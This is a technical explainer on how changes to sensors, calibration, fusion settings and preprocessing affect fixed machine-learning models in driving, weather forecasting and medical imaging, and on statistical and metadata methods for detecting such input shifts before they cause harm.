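*Feature fusion* happens inside the network. A separate encoder turns each sensor's data into features, which driving systems usually arrange on a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid, a map of the surroundings seen from above. A fusion block merges the two sensors' features in each cell, and the detection head, the last part of the network, finds objects in the merged grid. The features have no standard units or order, so a head with fixed weights usually works only with the encoders and fusion block it was trained with.

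*Decision fusion* runs a complete model for each sensor and combines the results. If the fusion method changes, each model still receives the same kind of input, so the change affects only components that use the combined results, such as a route planner.

| Change | Raw-data fusion | Feature fusion | Decision fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New alignment | Points carry the wrong pixels | Camera features land in the wrong cells | Detections stay the same, but matching them may fail |
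| New time offset | Points on moving objects carry the wrong pixels | Features of moving objects land in different cells | Positions of moving objects disagree |
| New weights or filter settings | Averaged readings change | Features mix in unfamiliar proportions | Positions, speeds and confidences shift |
| Missing sensor | Part of the input is empty | Part of the grid's features are empty or meaningless | The other detector carries on alone |
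| Replaced fusion algorithm | Input values or format change | The head receives features with a new meaning | The rules for the final list change |

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide data for estimating the effects on decision fusion. They ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on the same nuScenes scenes, which contain 187,544 labelled objects. Both detectors found the same 37.8% of the objects, the LiDAR detector alone found another 22.4%, and the camera detector alone found another 8.6%.

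A system that accepts an object if either detector reports it would therefore find 68.8% of the objects. Without the camera it would find 60.2%, and without the LiDAR 46.4%. If a software update made the system accept only objects that both detectors report, the share would fall to 37.8%, even though neither detector had changed. The stricter rule would also remove false alarms, which these figures leave out. For 16.8% of traffic cones but only 2.9% of trucks, the camera was the only detector that found the object, so losing the camera would matter much more at roadworks than on a motorway full of trucks.

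Decision fusion often includes a filter that combines each new measurement with a prediction:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K is between 0 and 1, and a lower K gives smoother but slower estimates. Suppose a simple tracker measures an object's position ten times a second and predicts that the object stays where it was between measurements. If the object moves at 20 metres per second, the estimate settles 2 m × (1 − K) / K behind it, which is 2 m for K = 0.5 and 8 m for K = 0.2. Better trackers also estimate speed, which removes this lag at constant speed but not when a car suddenly brakes. An engineer who lowers K to stop boxes from jittering on a display may therefore delay the information a fixed planner gets about braking cars.

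### How a wrong extrinsic attaches the wrong pixels

Suppose a LiDAR sits 0.4 m above a camera facing the same way. It records a point on a pedestrian 20 m ahead, 2 m to the right and 1 m below the LiDAR. The camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the image centre is at column 960 and row 540. Raw-data fusion takes three steps.

1. The software uses the extrinsics to convert the point to the camera's coordinates. The point is still 20 m ahead and 2 m to the right, but only 0.6 m below the camera.
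2. It uses the intrinsics to find the pixel. The column is 1,000 × 2 / 20 + 960 = 1,060, and the row is 1,000 × 0.6 / 20 + 540 = 570.
3. It reads the colour at that pixel and attaches it to the point.

If the extrinsics contain a sideways rotation error of 1 degree, the first step gives a slightly wrong direction and the second step returns column 1,078. A pedestrian 0.5 m wide covers 25 pixels at this distance, so if the correct pixel was in the middle, the new one is about 5 pixels beyond the pedestrian's edge. The third step may then attach the colour of a parked van. The point keeps its correct position but gets the wrong colour, while points on a wall on the pedestrian's other side get the colour of the pedestrian's clothes.

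The shift is about 18 pixels at any distance, but the pedestrian appears smaller in the image when farther away. Roughly 18% of the points on the pedestrian receive the wrong pixels at 5 m, about 70% at 20 m, and all of them beyond about 28 m. A check with someone standing just in front of the car would therefore miss most of the problem.

In feature fusion, the same error puts camera features in the wrong place on the grid. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) uses grid cells 0.5 m wide. An error of 1 degree displaces a feature by 0.87 m at 50 m, so it lands one or two cells away from the LiDAR features of the same object.

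### When the sensors disagree about the time

If the camera takes its image 50 milliseconds after the LiDAR scan and the software treats them as simultaneous, the two sensors disagree about the position of every moving object. For a car approaching at a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the error is

20 m/s × 0.05 s = 1 m

The direction of movement determines whether the error is mainly in distance or in pixel alignment. If the car is coming straight at the camera, its LiDAR points still fall on roughly the right pixels, but their distances are off by 1 m. If it crosses the camera's view 20 m away at the same speed, its points miss their pixels by 50 columns. A pedestrian crossing at the same distance at 1.5 metres per second moves only 7.5 cm in that time, or about 4 columns.

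The vehicle's own rotation also causes errors. A car turning at 20 degrees per second rotates 1 degree in 50 milliseconds, which produces the same error as the wrong extrinsic above, but only in bends. New extrinsics can't correct this, because the error disappears when the car drives straight. Testing a new camera driver in a parked car would not reveal the error.

Stacking several scans from one LiDAR is also a kind of fusion, and it requires the software to correct for the car's movement between scans. Narayanan and colleagues report that, on a benchmark that disturbs this correction, the mAP of CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR, fell from 59.3 to 11.0, and that of BEVFusion, a common camera-LiDAR detector, fell from 68.5 to 27.6. A change to the vehicle's motion sensor can therefore make a detector less accurate even if the detector never receives the motion data directly.

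### How much misalignment costs

Narayanan and colleagues tested versions of their detector with and without a module that learns to realign camera and LiDAR features. They added errors to the camera positions and orientations during testing and kept the LiDAR fixed. The table gives the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

| Error in the camera's pose | Without the alignment module | With it |
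|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 74.8 |
| 0.5 degrees and 5 cm | 70.8 | 73.4 |
| 1 degree and 10 cm | 67.9 | 71.6 |
| 2 degrees | about 64 | about 70 |

The last row is an estimate. The researchers state that at 2 degrees the module raised the score by 6.5 points and cut the loss by 52%. The module also raised the score by 1.6 points with correct calibration, so these figures imply a loss of about 9 points without it and 4 to 5 with it.

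A fixed detector of this kind loses 2.4 points at 0.5 degrees and roughly four times as much at 2 degrees. The losses are moderate, perhaps because the LiDAR data remain correct and the detector can still find most objects from their shape. But these figures are averages over ten classes and all distances, and the losses are probably larger for small, distant objects, where the camera contributes most and the pixel error is largest relative to the object.

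The evidence is weaker than it looks from the precise figures, because the errors are synthetic. A real knock may turn only one of six cameras, while heat may bend a whole roof rack. Narayanan and colleagues call 0.5 degrees a realistic drift, but they take this from earlier papers rather than measuring it on vehicles. They also report the same scores for the 0.5-degree test in two places, but describe it as including a 5 cm shift in one and as rotation only in the other.

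Most experiments on misalignment share these limits, and the researchers usually test a remedy of their own. The drop in performance without the remedy is more relevant to someone with a fixed detector, but researchers presenting a remedy have some incentive to choose conditions that make this drop large.

### When a sensor goes missing

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) presents Grace-BEV, an addition to existing detectors that helps them cope with sensor failures, and tests it on nuScenes in five failure settings. The table gives the mAP for one version of BEVFusion with and without Grace-BEV.

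| Setting | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| Both sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| LiDAR reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| LiDAR lost | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| LiDAR covers only the front 120 degrees | 20.2 | 41.1 |
| Objects fail to reflect the LiDAR pulses (rate 0.5) | 34.3 | 59.9 |
| All six cameras lost | 56.2 | 63.6 |

The ordinary detector loses 11 points without the cameras, but its score falls to about zero without the LiDAR. A camera-only detector scored 32.6 on the same scenes, so the images contained enough information for a usable result, but the fixed fusion network failed to use it. Zhang and colleagues say this happens because the detector learned to rely too heavily on the LiDAR and because the corrupted LiDAR features contaminate the merged grid. The problem isn't limited to one design, since all seven unmodified detectors in their comparison that combine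 cameras with LiDAR scored 0.0 or 0.1 without the LiDAR.

The result with a limited LiDAR view fits the same explanation. When the LiDAR covers 120 of 360 degrees, a third of the scene, BEVFusion keeps 30% of its score. It probably works normally where it has LiDAR data and finds almost nothing elsewhere, even though the cameras still cover the full circle.

One of the tests also isolates the effect of changing a fusion weight. Grace-BEV builds two versions of the camera features, one that uses the LiDAR's distances and one that doesn't, and mixes them:

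mixture = α × (version with LiDAR) + (1 − α) × (version without LiDAR)

A small network chooses α for each scene. Zhang and colleagues kept all the trained weights and replaced this choice with a constant α of 0.5. The mAP fell from 46.9 to 25.6 with a four-beam LiDAR and from 63.6 to 51.6 without cameras. Changing a single setting outside the fixed parts of a network can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a hardware fault. They report this result only for failing sensors, so the loss with healthy ones may be much smaller.

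Replacing the fusion block also requires retraining the model. Zhang and colleagues retrained each detector after adding their block, so the right-hand column gives results for new models and doesn't show how to repair a fixed one.

How well a detector works without one of its sensors depends in large part on its training. Narayanan and colleagues hid one sensor's data at random during 15% of training, and their detector kept 67% of its mAP without LiDAR and 85% without cameras. But this kind of training isn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to plain BEVFusion, the mAP without LiDAR reached only 12.1, and the mAP with both sensors working fell to 56.1. An operator should ask a supplier for results with each sensor missing, as well as whether the model was trained with missing sensors.

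The test also has to reproduce what the operator's own software sends the model when a sensor fails. Zhang and colleagues represented a lost LiDAR as an empty point cloud and lost cameras as black images. If the software instead repeats the last good frame, the model receives complete, plausible input that becomes more outdated with each repeat. This resembles a growing time offset, and results for empty inputs are little help in predicting its effect.

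### A driving policy that reads another model's features

Sometimes the fixed model's input is the output of another model. A common example is a *driving policy*, a network that sets the steering and speed based on a perception network's output features. If an operator installs new cameras and retrains only the perception network, the policy is the fixed model and the perception network is part of its input chain.

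*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the CARLA driving simulator. The driving policy received features from a network that combined camera and LiDAR data. On each route of about 300 m, the car had to turn right at a junction without traffic lights and merge into dense traffic. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other errors.

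| Perception network | Route completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| The original one | 100% | 98.6 |
| Retrained from a new random start, same sensors | 53.9% | 34.9 |
| Trained for a new camera set-up | 34.3% | 15.3 |

The middle row is surprising because nothing about the sensors, the training data or the network's design had changed. The retrained network also performed about as well as the old one when each used its own decoder, the part that turns features into a labelled map of the road. The overlap with the true map was 0.586 for the retrained network and 0.593 for the old one. When the researchers connected the retrained network to the old decoder, the overlap fell to 0.203.

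Suppose, for example, that the old perception network outputs two numbers, the distance to the car ahead and its speed, and the policy brakes when the first is small. If the new network outputs the same two numbers in the opposite order, no information is lost, but the policy now brakes for slow cars far away and fails to brake for fast ones nearby. Real features are harder to interpret, but training is just as unlikely to put them in the same order twice.

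Li and colleagues provide good evidence that the new features still contained the information the policy needed, but in a different arrangement. They fitted a linear conversion from the new features to the old ones, which raised the driving score from 34.9 to 96.0 without any change to the policy.

In the last row, the sensors changed too. Six cameras, most with 70-degree views, replaced four with 120-degree views, and the camera positions changed. The driving score was about 20 points lower than after retraining with the same sensors. This is a rough estimate of the new cameras' effect, because each score comes from one pair of networks and a score near zero can't fall much further. The same kind of linear conversion raised this score only to 43.8, so the new cameras seem to have changed the features in a more complicated way.

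The experiment covers a single simulated scenario and uses a policy that reads a compact set of features, which makes it especially sensitive to changes in the perception network. A policy that receives a list of objects with positions in metres should be less affected by retraining that network. Still, the result is a strong warning against approving an update just because the new perception network scores as well as the old one, since both updates in the experiment would have passed that test.

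### Weather models and their starting point

AI weather models need the current state of the whole atmosphere as input, but no set of instruments measures all of it. They therefore start from an *analysis*, an estimate that forecasting centres make by combining recent observations with a short-range forecast. The method works like the tracking filter above, giving more weight to whichever source the centre trusts more.

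Most of these models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023) describes ERA5 as the best possible reconstruction of this kind, but it isn't available in time for live forecasts. Operators instead start the models from a current analysis, which changes whenever a centre upgrades its software.

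ECMWF upgraded its forecasting system, the IFS, from version 49r1 to 50r1 on 12 May 2026. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that the new version has a new ocean and sea-ice model and can use all observations of air temperature 2 m above the ground. Most surface forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based model improved by 1% to 4%.

Before the upgrade, Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026), in *Farewell to the external AI models*, ran five AI models with fixed weights from both the old and the new analysis over the same two months. Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet performed about as well from the new analysis as from the old one, but GraphCast, Aurora and ECMWF's own AIFS performed worse from the new one.

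All three models that got worse had gone through *fine-tuning*, a final stage of training on a smaller set of data. For AIFS, these data were ECMWF's own analyses from 2016 to 2023. Fine-tuning helps a model work with the analysis it will receive in use, but it also seems to make the model depend more on that version of the analysis. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because there are only five models and they differ in many other ways.

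(The comparison has one complication. For conditions higher in the atmosphere, the researchers scored each forecast against the analysis from the same version, so the standard of truth changed along with the input. For conditions near the ground they used weather stations, and the results were similar but more variable. The decline is therefore unlikely to come only from the new standard.)

GraphCast's mean temperature error over the northern hemisphere hardly changed, but after six days its forecasts were colder and less accurate than before over north-eastern Europe and Russia. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues suspect that the new treatment of sea ice is the cause.

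On the day of the upgrade, ECMWF replaced the version of its own model, AIFS, that produces many forecasts at once, because the old version performed worse from the new analysis (ECMWF, 2026). It also stopped running the four external models, partly because newer ones had overtaken them. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the new AIFS had trained on five months of trial data from the upgraded system. Even so, when they scored each version against its own analysis, the new AIFS had errors in Arctic air temperature up to 30% larger than those of the old AIFS with the old analysis. The deterioration was less evident when measured against observations.

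The size of such an effect depends on how errors grow. An AI weather model typically predicts the weather a few hours ahead, takes its own prediction as the next input, and repeats this up to the end of the forecast. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) warns that this can amplify small differences at the start. If the error grows exponentially from E₀, it is E₀ × e^(λt) after time t. A worse analysis that multiplies the initial error by e^(λτ) gives

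E₀ × e^(λτ) × e^(λt) = E₀ × e^(λ(t + τ))

so the forecast is as inaccurate as one that started τ hours earlier. *HealDA* (2026) reports almost exactly this pattern. The researchers ran one fixed model, FCN3, from ERA5 and from an analysis made by another AI system, on 128 dates in 2022. The errors grew at about the same rate, and the forecasts from the AI-made analysis were as good as if they had started 18 hours earlier. The change of input cost accuracy, but it didn't destabilise the model.

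*WeatherBench 2* (2023) also found a limited effect. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had very similar scores whether they started from ERA5 or from ECMWF's operational analysis of the time. This doesn't contradict the 2026 results, because the GraphCast version in that test had been fine-tuned for operational use and the 2026 upgrade changed the ocean and sea ice more than usual. If a model performs well with one analysis, that is weak evidence that it will perform well with the next version.

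Switching to another centre's analysis can also affect forecasts. NOAA (2025), the US weather agency, describes a blind comparison of week-ahead GraphCast forecasts. Forecasters found that the version started from ECMWF's analysis placed large weather systems better than the version started from the American analysis. The comparison can't show whether this is because ECMWF's analysis is more accurate or because it is closer to ERA5, which ECMWF also produced.

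*Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) offers some evidence that the mismatch matters in itself. A version of GraphCast tuned to the Canadian analysis clearly outperformed the original when both started from that analysis, so better forecasts were possible from the Canadian data than the fixed model produced. But part of the gain came from training on more recent weather, because tuning on recent ERA5 data also helped.

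A fixed model can sometimes correct much of the difference that a change in fusion makes to its input. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) describes a model trained on a global analysis with a more detailed American one inserted over the United States, and then started from the global analysis alone. Within the first six-hour step, the model removed large errors over the Great Plains and along the coasts. It had apparently learned from its training data how to correct the global analysis there. Its forecasts still differed from those it made with the detailed analysis included, but these differences were small compared with the initial difference between the two analyses.

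## Detecting that the input has changed

Operators often learn about a change in the input chain only from its effects. In Grampian, recalls had already jumped when researchers checked the image headers. To detect changes earlier, operators first need to know what the chain consisted of at the system's last validation.

### Keeping a record

The table lists what an operator should record for each deployed model.

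| Entry | Example | Change it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor model and serial number | Mammography unit 3 | A replacement during a repair |
| Firmware and acquisition software | Version 1.7 | A supplier's upgrade |
| Calibration file | Name, date and checksum | An edited focal length |
| Processing libraries | Exact versions of Pillow and OpenCV | A different resizing method |
| Units | Reflectance × 10,000, no offset | A new offset in satellite files |
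| Value range | −2.12 to 2.25 for the red channel | A skipped or altered scaling step |
| Colour order | Red, green, blue | Swapped channels |
| Timing | Camera 5 ms after LiDAR, 20 scans a second | A new camera driver |
| Fusion settings | Filter weight K = 0.5, five stacked scans | Smoother but slower tracking |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. It changes if someone edits the file, even if the name stays the same.

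A record kept by hand works only if the person keeping it hears about every change. A supplier's engineer may install new software during a maintenance visit, a phone may update overnight, and a cloud service may change its processing without touching the customer's computers. The record then still lists the old version, and anyone who consults it will wrongly believe that nothing has changed. It may also be incomplete from the start. *ML-EXray* (Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues, 2021) reports that many choices made in training go undocumented and are lost when another team builds the app.

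An automatic check is more reliable. It reads the device and version from every file and raises an alert when a value differs from the record. In Grampian, such a check could have flagged the upgrade on the first set of images from each unit. The check also raises an alert for every harmless patch, but someone can usually clear these quickly.

A metadata check can't catch changes that don't alter the metadata, such as a camera knocked out of position, a dirty lens or a setting changed without updating the version number.

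### Replaying stored inputs

*Replay* means running stored raw data through the old and new processing software and comparing the results. The best place to compare them is the final model input, after all resizing and scaling. If every value is identical, the new software has no effect on those inputs. If some values differ, the next step is to check whether each difference is within a stated tolerance:

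|new − old| ≤ a + r × |old|

Here a is the absolute tolerance and r is the relative tolerance. Suppose a new JPEG decoder changes some red pixels by one brightness level out of 255. After the common scaling recipe, this difference becomes 1 / 255 / 0.229, or about 0.017. With a = 0.02 and r = 0, the check still passes, but it fails if a wrong recipe turns white into 1 instead of 2.25.

Inputs within the tolerance can still reduce accuracy. In *SysNoise*, changing only the decoder reduced one small network's accuracy by 2 points. An engineer should therefore also check the average difference. Rounding errors of 0.015 in both directions mostly cancel out, whereas an increase of 0.015 in every pixel brightens the whole image.

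Replay can also identify the fault. In an example from Qiu and colleagues, the software compares the two inputs and, if they differ, swaps the red and blue channels in one and compares them again. If they now match, the colour order was wrong. Similar checks work for orientation and value range. These faults cause no error message. For example, a network trained on values from −1 to 1 will still run on values from 0 to 1. Qiu and colleagues report that correcting deployment faults, including some inside the model's software, improved accuracy by up to 30%.

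The stored examples should include awkward cases, such as portrait photos, very dark images, images with odd dimensions and 16-bit values above 32,767. An error in handling signed numbers would not show up in ordinary dark images.

Replay can't reveal changes that take effect before the device saves the file, such as a new or ageing sensor, a moved camera or new firmware. To check for these, an operator can regularly record a test target, such as a colour chart for a camera or an object of known structure for an X-ray machine. A target reveals changes only in the properties it was designed to test. A plain grey card shows a change in brightness but not a loss of sharpness. Paired capture gives a more complete comparison when both sensors are available.

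### Statistical tests

An operator without paired data can still compare recent inputs with a reference set from the time of validation. The simplest test compares the average brightness of each colour channel. If m is the mean across a set of n images and s the standard deviation between images, then

z = (m_new − m_old) / √(s_new² / n_new + s_old² / n_old)

A z value above about 2 or below about −2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The spreads should be compared separately, because an image can lose half its contrast and keep the same mean.

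The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* compares whole distributions. Let F(v) be the share of images whose brightness, or any other measured quantity, is at most v. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

D = max |F_new(v) − F_old(v)|

With n images in each set, D is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(2/n). Someone who tests 20 quantities this way would expect one false alarm if nothing had changed. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests.

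*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares many features at once. A function k gives the similarity of two images, from nearly 0 for very different features to 1 for identical ones. Then

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.8 between two old images, 0.8 between two new images, and 0.7 between an old image and a new one, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.2. It would be close to 0 if both sets came from the same distribution. To test significance, the software shuffles the images between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets give a value at least as large.

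The last method trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then tests it on images it has not seen. If the two sets are the same size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about half the time. An accuracy of 51% is statistically significant with 10,000 test images but not with 200.

Larger samples make all these tests more sensitive, including to changes that hardly matter. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution, and a software update raises every score by 0.05 standard deviations. The largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is 0.020.

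| Images in each set | D needed for significance | Likely result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.192 | Not detected |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | Usually not detected |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | Usually detected |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | Almost certainly detected |

If the decision threshold is three standard deviations above the old mean, the update raises the number of alarms from 13.5 to 15.9 per 10,000 cases. Most operators could tolerate that increase, but with 100,000 images in each set, the test will show a highly significant shift.

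Conversely, the test can miss a serious fault that affects few images. If one machine in a hundred starts sending garbage, the pooled curves can differ by at most 0.01, and the test needs about 37,000 images in each set to detect a difference that small. Comparing that machine's images with its own earlier ones would require very few.

### How well the tests work

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is an influential early comparison of methods for detecting shifts in input data. It tested them on two collections of small images with ten kinds of simulated shift, including noise, rotation and missing classes. The best method applied Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to the outputs of an ordinary image classifier. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to separate old images from new ones detected 21%, 51% and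 67% with the same numbers of images. Mild noise was especially hard to detect, and the best method caught it only 10% of the time even with 10,000 images.

Medical studies with real scanners give a different ranking. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* changed the mix of scanners in a set of mammograms. With 250 new examinations, a test of the model's outputs detected only 25% of these changes, while tests of image features detected at least 80%, except when the features came from an untrained network. The model estimated breast density, and its outputs probably changed little with the scanner, so missing the change may have been harmless. The same scanners could still affect another model.

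Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared tests for detecting shift on a collection of 130,486 retinal images. They imitated a change in acquisition by making lower-quality images more common. A classifier trained on 1,000 images to recognise the shift detected it in 81% of trials with 100 test images and in every trial with 500. A form of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test detected it in only 42% of trials with 500 test images. However, the classifier is slow to set up, because the operator first has to collect enough new images to train it, and by then the new imaging chain has been in use for some time.

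A detected shift may come from a change in the patients rather than the equipment. The monitor described in *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* flagged X-rays from a different manufacturer's equipment (p < 0.001), but it also flagged a change in patients' ages with equal significance.

The 2024 study of shift identification offers a partial solution. Its method uses the model's outputs to estimate how common each diagnosis is in the new data, then resamples the reference images to match these frequencies and compares the features again. If the difference disappears, the method attributes the shift to disease frequency. If it remains, the images have changed, and a further test of the outputs checks whether disease frequency changed too. With 500 new images, or 250 mammography examinations, the method correctly identified 89% of scanner shifts on average.

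This is good evidence that the method can separate scanner shifts from changes in disease frequency in such data, but it may do worse in a case like Grampian. If new processing inflates the scores, the first step may treat the increase as more disease, and the method could then report a mixed shift when only the processing had changed. The method also can't distinguish new scanners from new patients, so an operator needs the metadata or a comparison over the same period between devices with and without the update.

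*Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* describes another test for a change in disease frequency. It applies Roschewitz and colleagues' rescaling to the new scores and measures how much they change. A scanner change also affects the scores, so a large change in them is weak evidence that disease has become more common unless the equipment has stayed the same.

### Detecting a misaligned sensor

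A statistical test on single images may miss a camera or LiDAR that has turned slightly, because the scenes still look normal. Detectors built for this problem use geometry instead. If a car drives straight ahead, stationary objects should appear to move straight back. With a LiDAR turned 2 degrees to the side, those objects also appear to drift sideways, by 35 cm for every 10 m driven.

In *FlowCalib*, Tahiraj, Wittal and Lienkamp (2026) trained a network to recognise such patterns and tested it on nuScenes data with artificial rotations. It detected 90% of errors between 2 and 5 degrees. For errors between 0.5 and 2 degrees, the paper's text gives a detection rate of 74%, but its results table gives about 80%. The table lists 74% for correctly aligned sensors, which means the detector raised a false alarm in 26% of those cases.

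The system makes a decision for each keyframe, and nuScenes has two keyframes a second, so a driver would get a false alarm about every two seconds. If the system instead waited for five alarms in a row, and the frames were independent, it would detect a typical small error after about 5 seconds and raise a false alarm about every 9 minutes. Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so the improvement in practice would probably be smaller.

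Waiting does not help detect a sensor that has tilted only up or down. The detector flagged 25% of these errors, which is no better than its false-alarm rate on aligned sensors. Tahiraj and colleagues explain that such a tilt moves everything in the scene in much the same way, which leaves no distinctive pattern. They also remove the ground from the data before the analysis, although other methods use the ground to measure this tilt. A separate ground check could detect these errors.

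Another detector compares a LiDAR's output with a camera's. *Cal or No Cal?* (Tahiraj, Swadiryus et al., 2025) reports about 99% accuracy on artificial errors in KITTI data, with no false alarms. The network was trained only on position and rotation errors, but it also detected 88% to 93% of errors in the camera's internal geometry. These results are probably optimistic, because the tests left out borderline errors and used a single recorded sequence from a well-studied dataset.

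This detector can't identify which of the two sensors has moved. The 2026 study found that turning the LiDAR by 3 degrees clearly reduced the accuracy of four fusion models, while turning the camera 3 degrees the other way had little effect, even though the two sensors were equally misaligned in both cases. An automatic repair that always adjusts the LiDAR would therefore reduce accuracy further if the camera had moved.

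### Monitoring in operation

An operator can track input statistics, the distribution of the model's scores, and the *action rate* over time. The action rate is the share of cases that trigger an action, such as a recall. The operator needs to track each of these separately for every device and software version, because pooling the data hides changes limited to one of them.

Suppose five mammography units each screen 40 women a day, and the AI recalls 10% of them. An alarm goes off if a daily count is more than three standard deviations above normal, which for one unit means 10 or more recalls. If an upgrade triples one unit's recall rate, that unit's alarm has an 80% chance of going off on the first day. With a single pooled count for all five units, the chance is only about 17%. However, the five separate alarms produce more false alarms than the pooled one, about one every 40 working days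 in total.

Smaller changes take much longer to find. A rise in the recall rate from 10% to 12% on one unit becomes clear only after about 2,000 women, or 50 working days. Score distributions usually reveal a change sooner because they include every case, not just those that cross the threshold. For example, if every score rises by 0.3 standard deviations, the change is detectable in the average score after about 100 cases and in the recall rate after about 200.

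The type of control chart also affects the delay. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, recommend a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, for small lasting shifts:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − μ − k)

Here x is today's value, μ the normal mean, and k an allowance, often half the normal standard deviation σ. Small excesses add up from day to day, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. The table compares charts for a daily average that rises by one standard deviation and stays there. It uses standard quality-control calculations, which assume that daily values are independent and normally distributed and that the charts raise alarms for both rises and falls.

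| Chart | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Single day beyond 3σ | 44 days | 370 days |
| CUSUM, h = 4σ | 8 days | 168 days |
| CUSUM, h = 5σ | 10 days | 465 days |

For this kind of change, the CUSUM with the higher limit is better than the simple chart on both measures. The simple chart is still useful for sudden large changes, and an operator can run both charts. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends first fixing an acceptable rate of false alarms, then choosing the chart that detects important changes fastest.

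In simulations by Zamzmi and colleagues, a CUSUM of image features detected a switch from adult to child chest X-rays within a day, and a switch to CT images taken at the wrong angle within a few days. Both changes are much larger than a typical processing update, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly the method would detect one. Simple measures such as brightness and texture could not even separate chest X-rays from other X-rays.

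Real data can also arrive too slowly for a test to detect a change promptly. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group. When the researchers increased the share of male patients, their test detected the change with 4,000 images but not with 500. They point out that a small provider may need months to take 4,000 X-rays.

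| What the operator monitors | Delay | Common false alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | One file | Harmless patches | Changes that leave the metadata alone |
| Input statistics | From dozens of images to thousands | New patients or scenes, and tiny shifts in large samples | Properties that the chosen statistics don't measure |
| Score distribution | About 100 cases for a moderate shift | A change in how common the disease is | Flips in opposite directions that cancel out |
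| Action rate | A day for a threefold rise, weeks for a small one | The same, plus chance in small daily counts | Score changes that don't cross the threshold |

### Why the size of a shift does not give the harm

When COVID-19 reached the hospitals in Kore and colleagues' study, their detector flagged the shift in the X-rays after a delay, but the model's average AUC hardly changed. In Grampian, by contrast, the upgrade made the AI recall far more women, though it barely affected the radiologists' results.

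A model with two features shows how both cases can occur. Suppose its score equals the first feature, so the second has no effect. If a new sensor changes the second feature from 5 to 50, any test that includes that feature will detect a very large shift, but no decision will change. If the sensor instead causes a tiny shift in the first feature, decisions can flip for inputs that score close to the threshold, as in the toy alarm model.

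In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) created harmless changes in real chest X-ray networks by altering the internal features only in directions that the final layer ignores. The outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. A monitor of the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while a monitor of the outputs never did.

They also applied 30 artificial image changes, such as blur and noise, to two networks. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. These rates don't show which monitor is better, because the best predictor of harm depended on how they measured harm. The average change in the model's probabilities best predicted increases in the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of those probabilities. A feature-based measure best predicted losses in AUC, while the average change in probabilities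 predicted them worse than guessing the average loss.

These predictions are limited because the image changes were artificial and both networks had AUCs below the minimum that Badea and colleagues had set in advance. The result with unchanged outputs is much more certain, since it follows from the algebra and also held in two better networks.

Measuring harm therefore requires some correct answers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a first check that needs few labels, for operators who have trained a classifier to separate old inputs from new. An expert labels only the cases that the classifier most confidently identifies as new, and the operator checks the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this meant labeling 0.1% to 1% of the images. The model may do worse on these cases than on the new data as a whole because they are the most unusual, so a bad result justifies a proper test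 but doesn't measure the overall harm.

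## Deciding which changes need assessment before use

Monitoring reveals a change only after it has reached the model. An *impact assessment* is a documented check, made before use, of what a change does to the model's inputs, its outputs and the risk of the system. Operators can't fully assess every patch, so they need a way to decide which changes require an assessment. Legal rules partly determine this for medical devices, high-risk systems in the EU and military systems. Operators still need a technical check, because a change that requires no regulator's approval may triple a recall rate.

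### Medical devices in the United States

US rules apply to the whole device, so they can cover a change outside the model's weights. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. For these devices, a binding regulation, 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), requires a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and before a major change in the intended use. For devices that need full premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.39(a) is broader, covering any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions.

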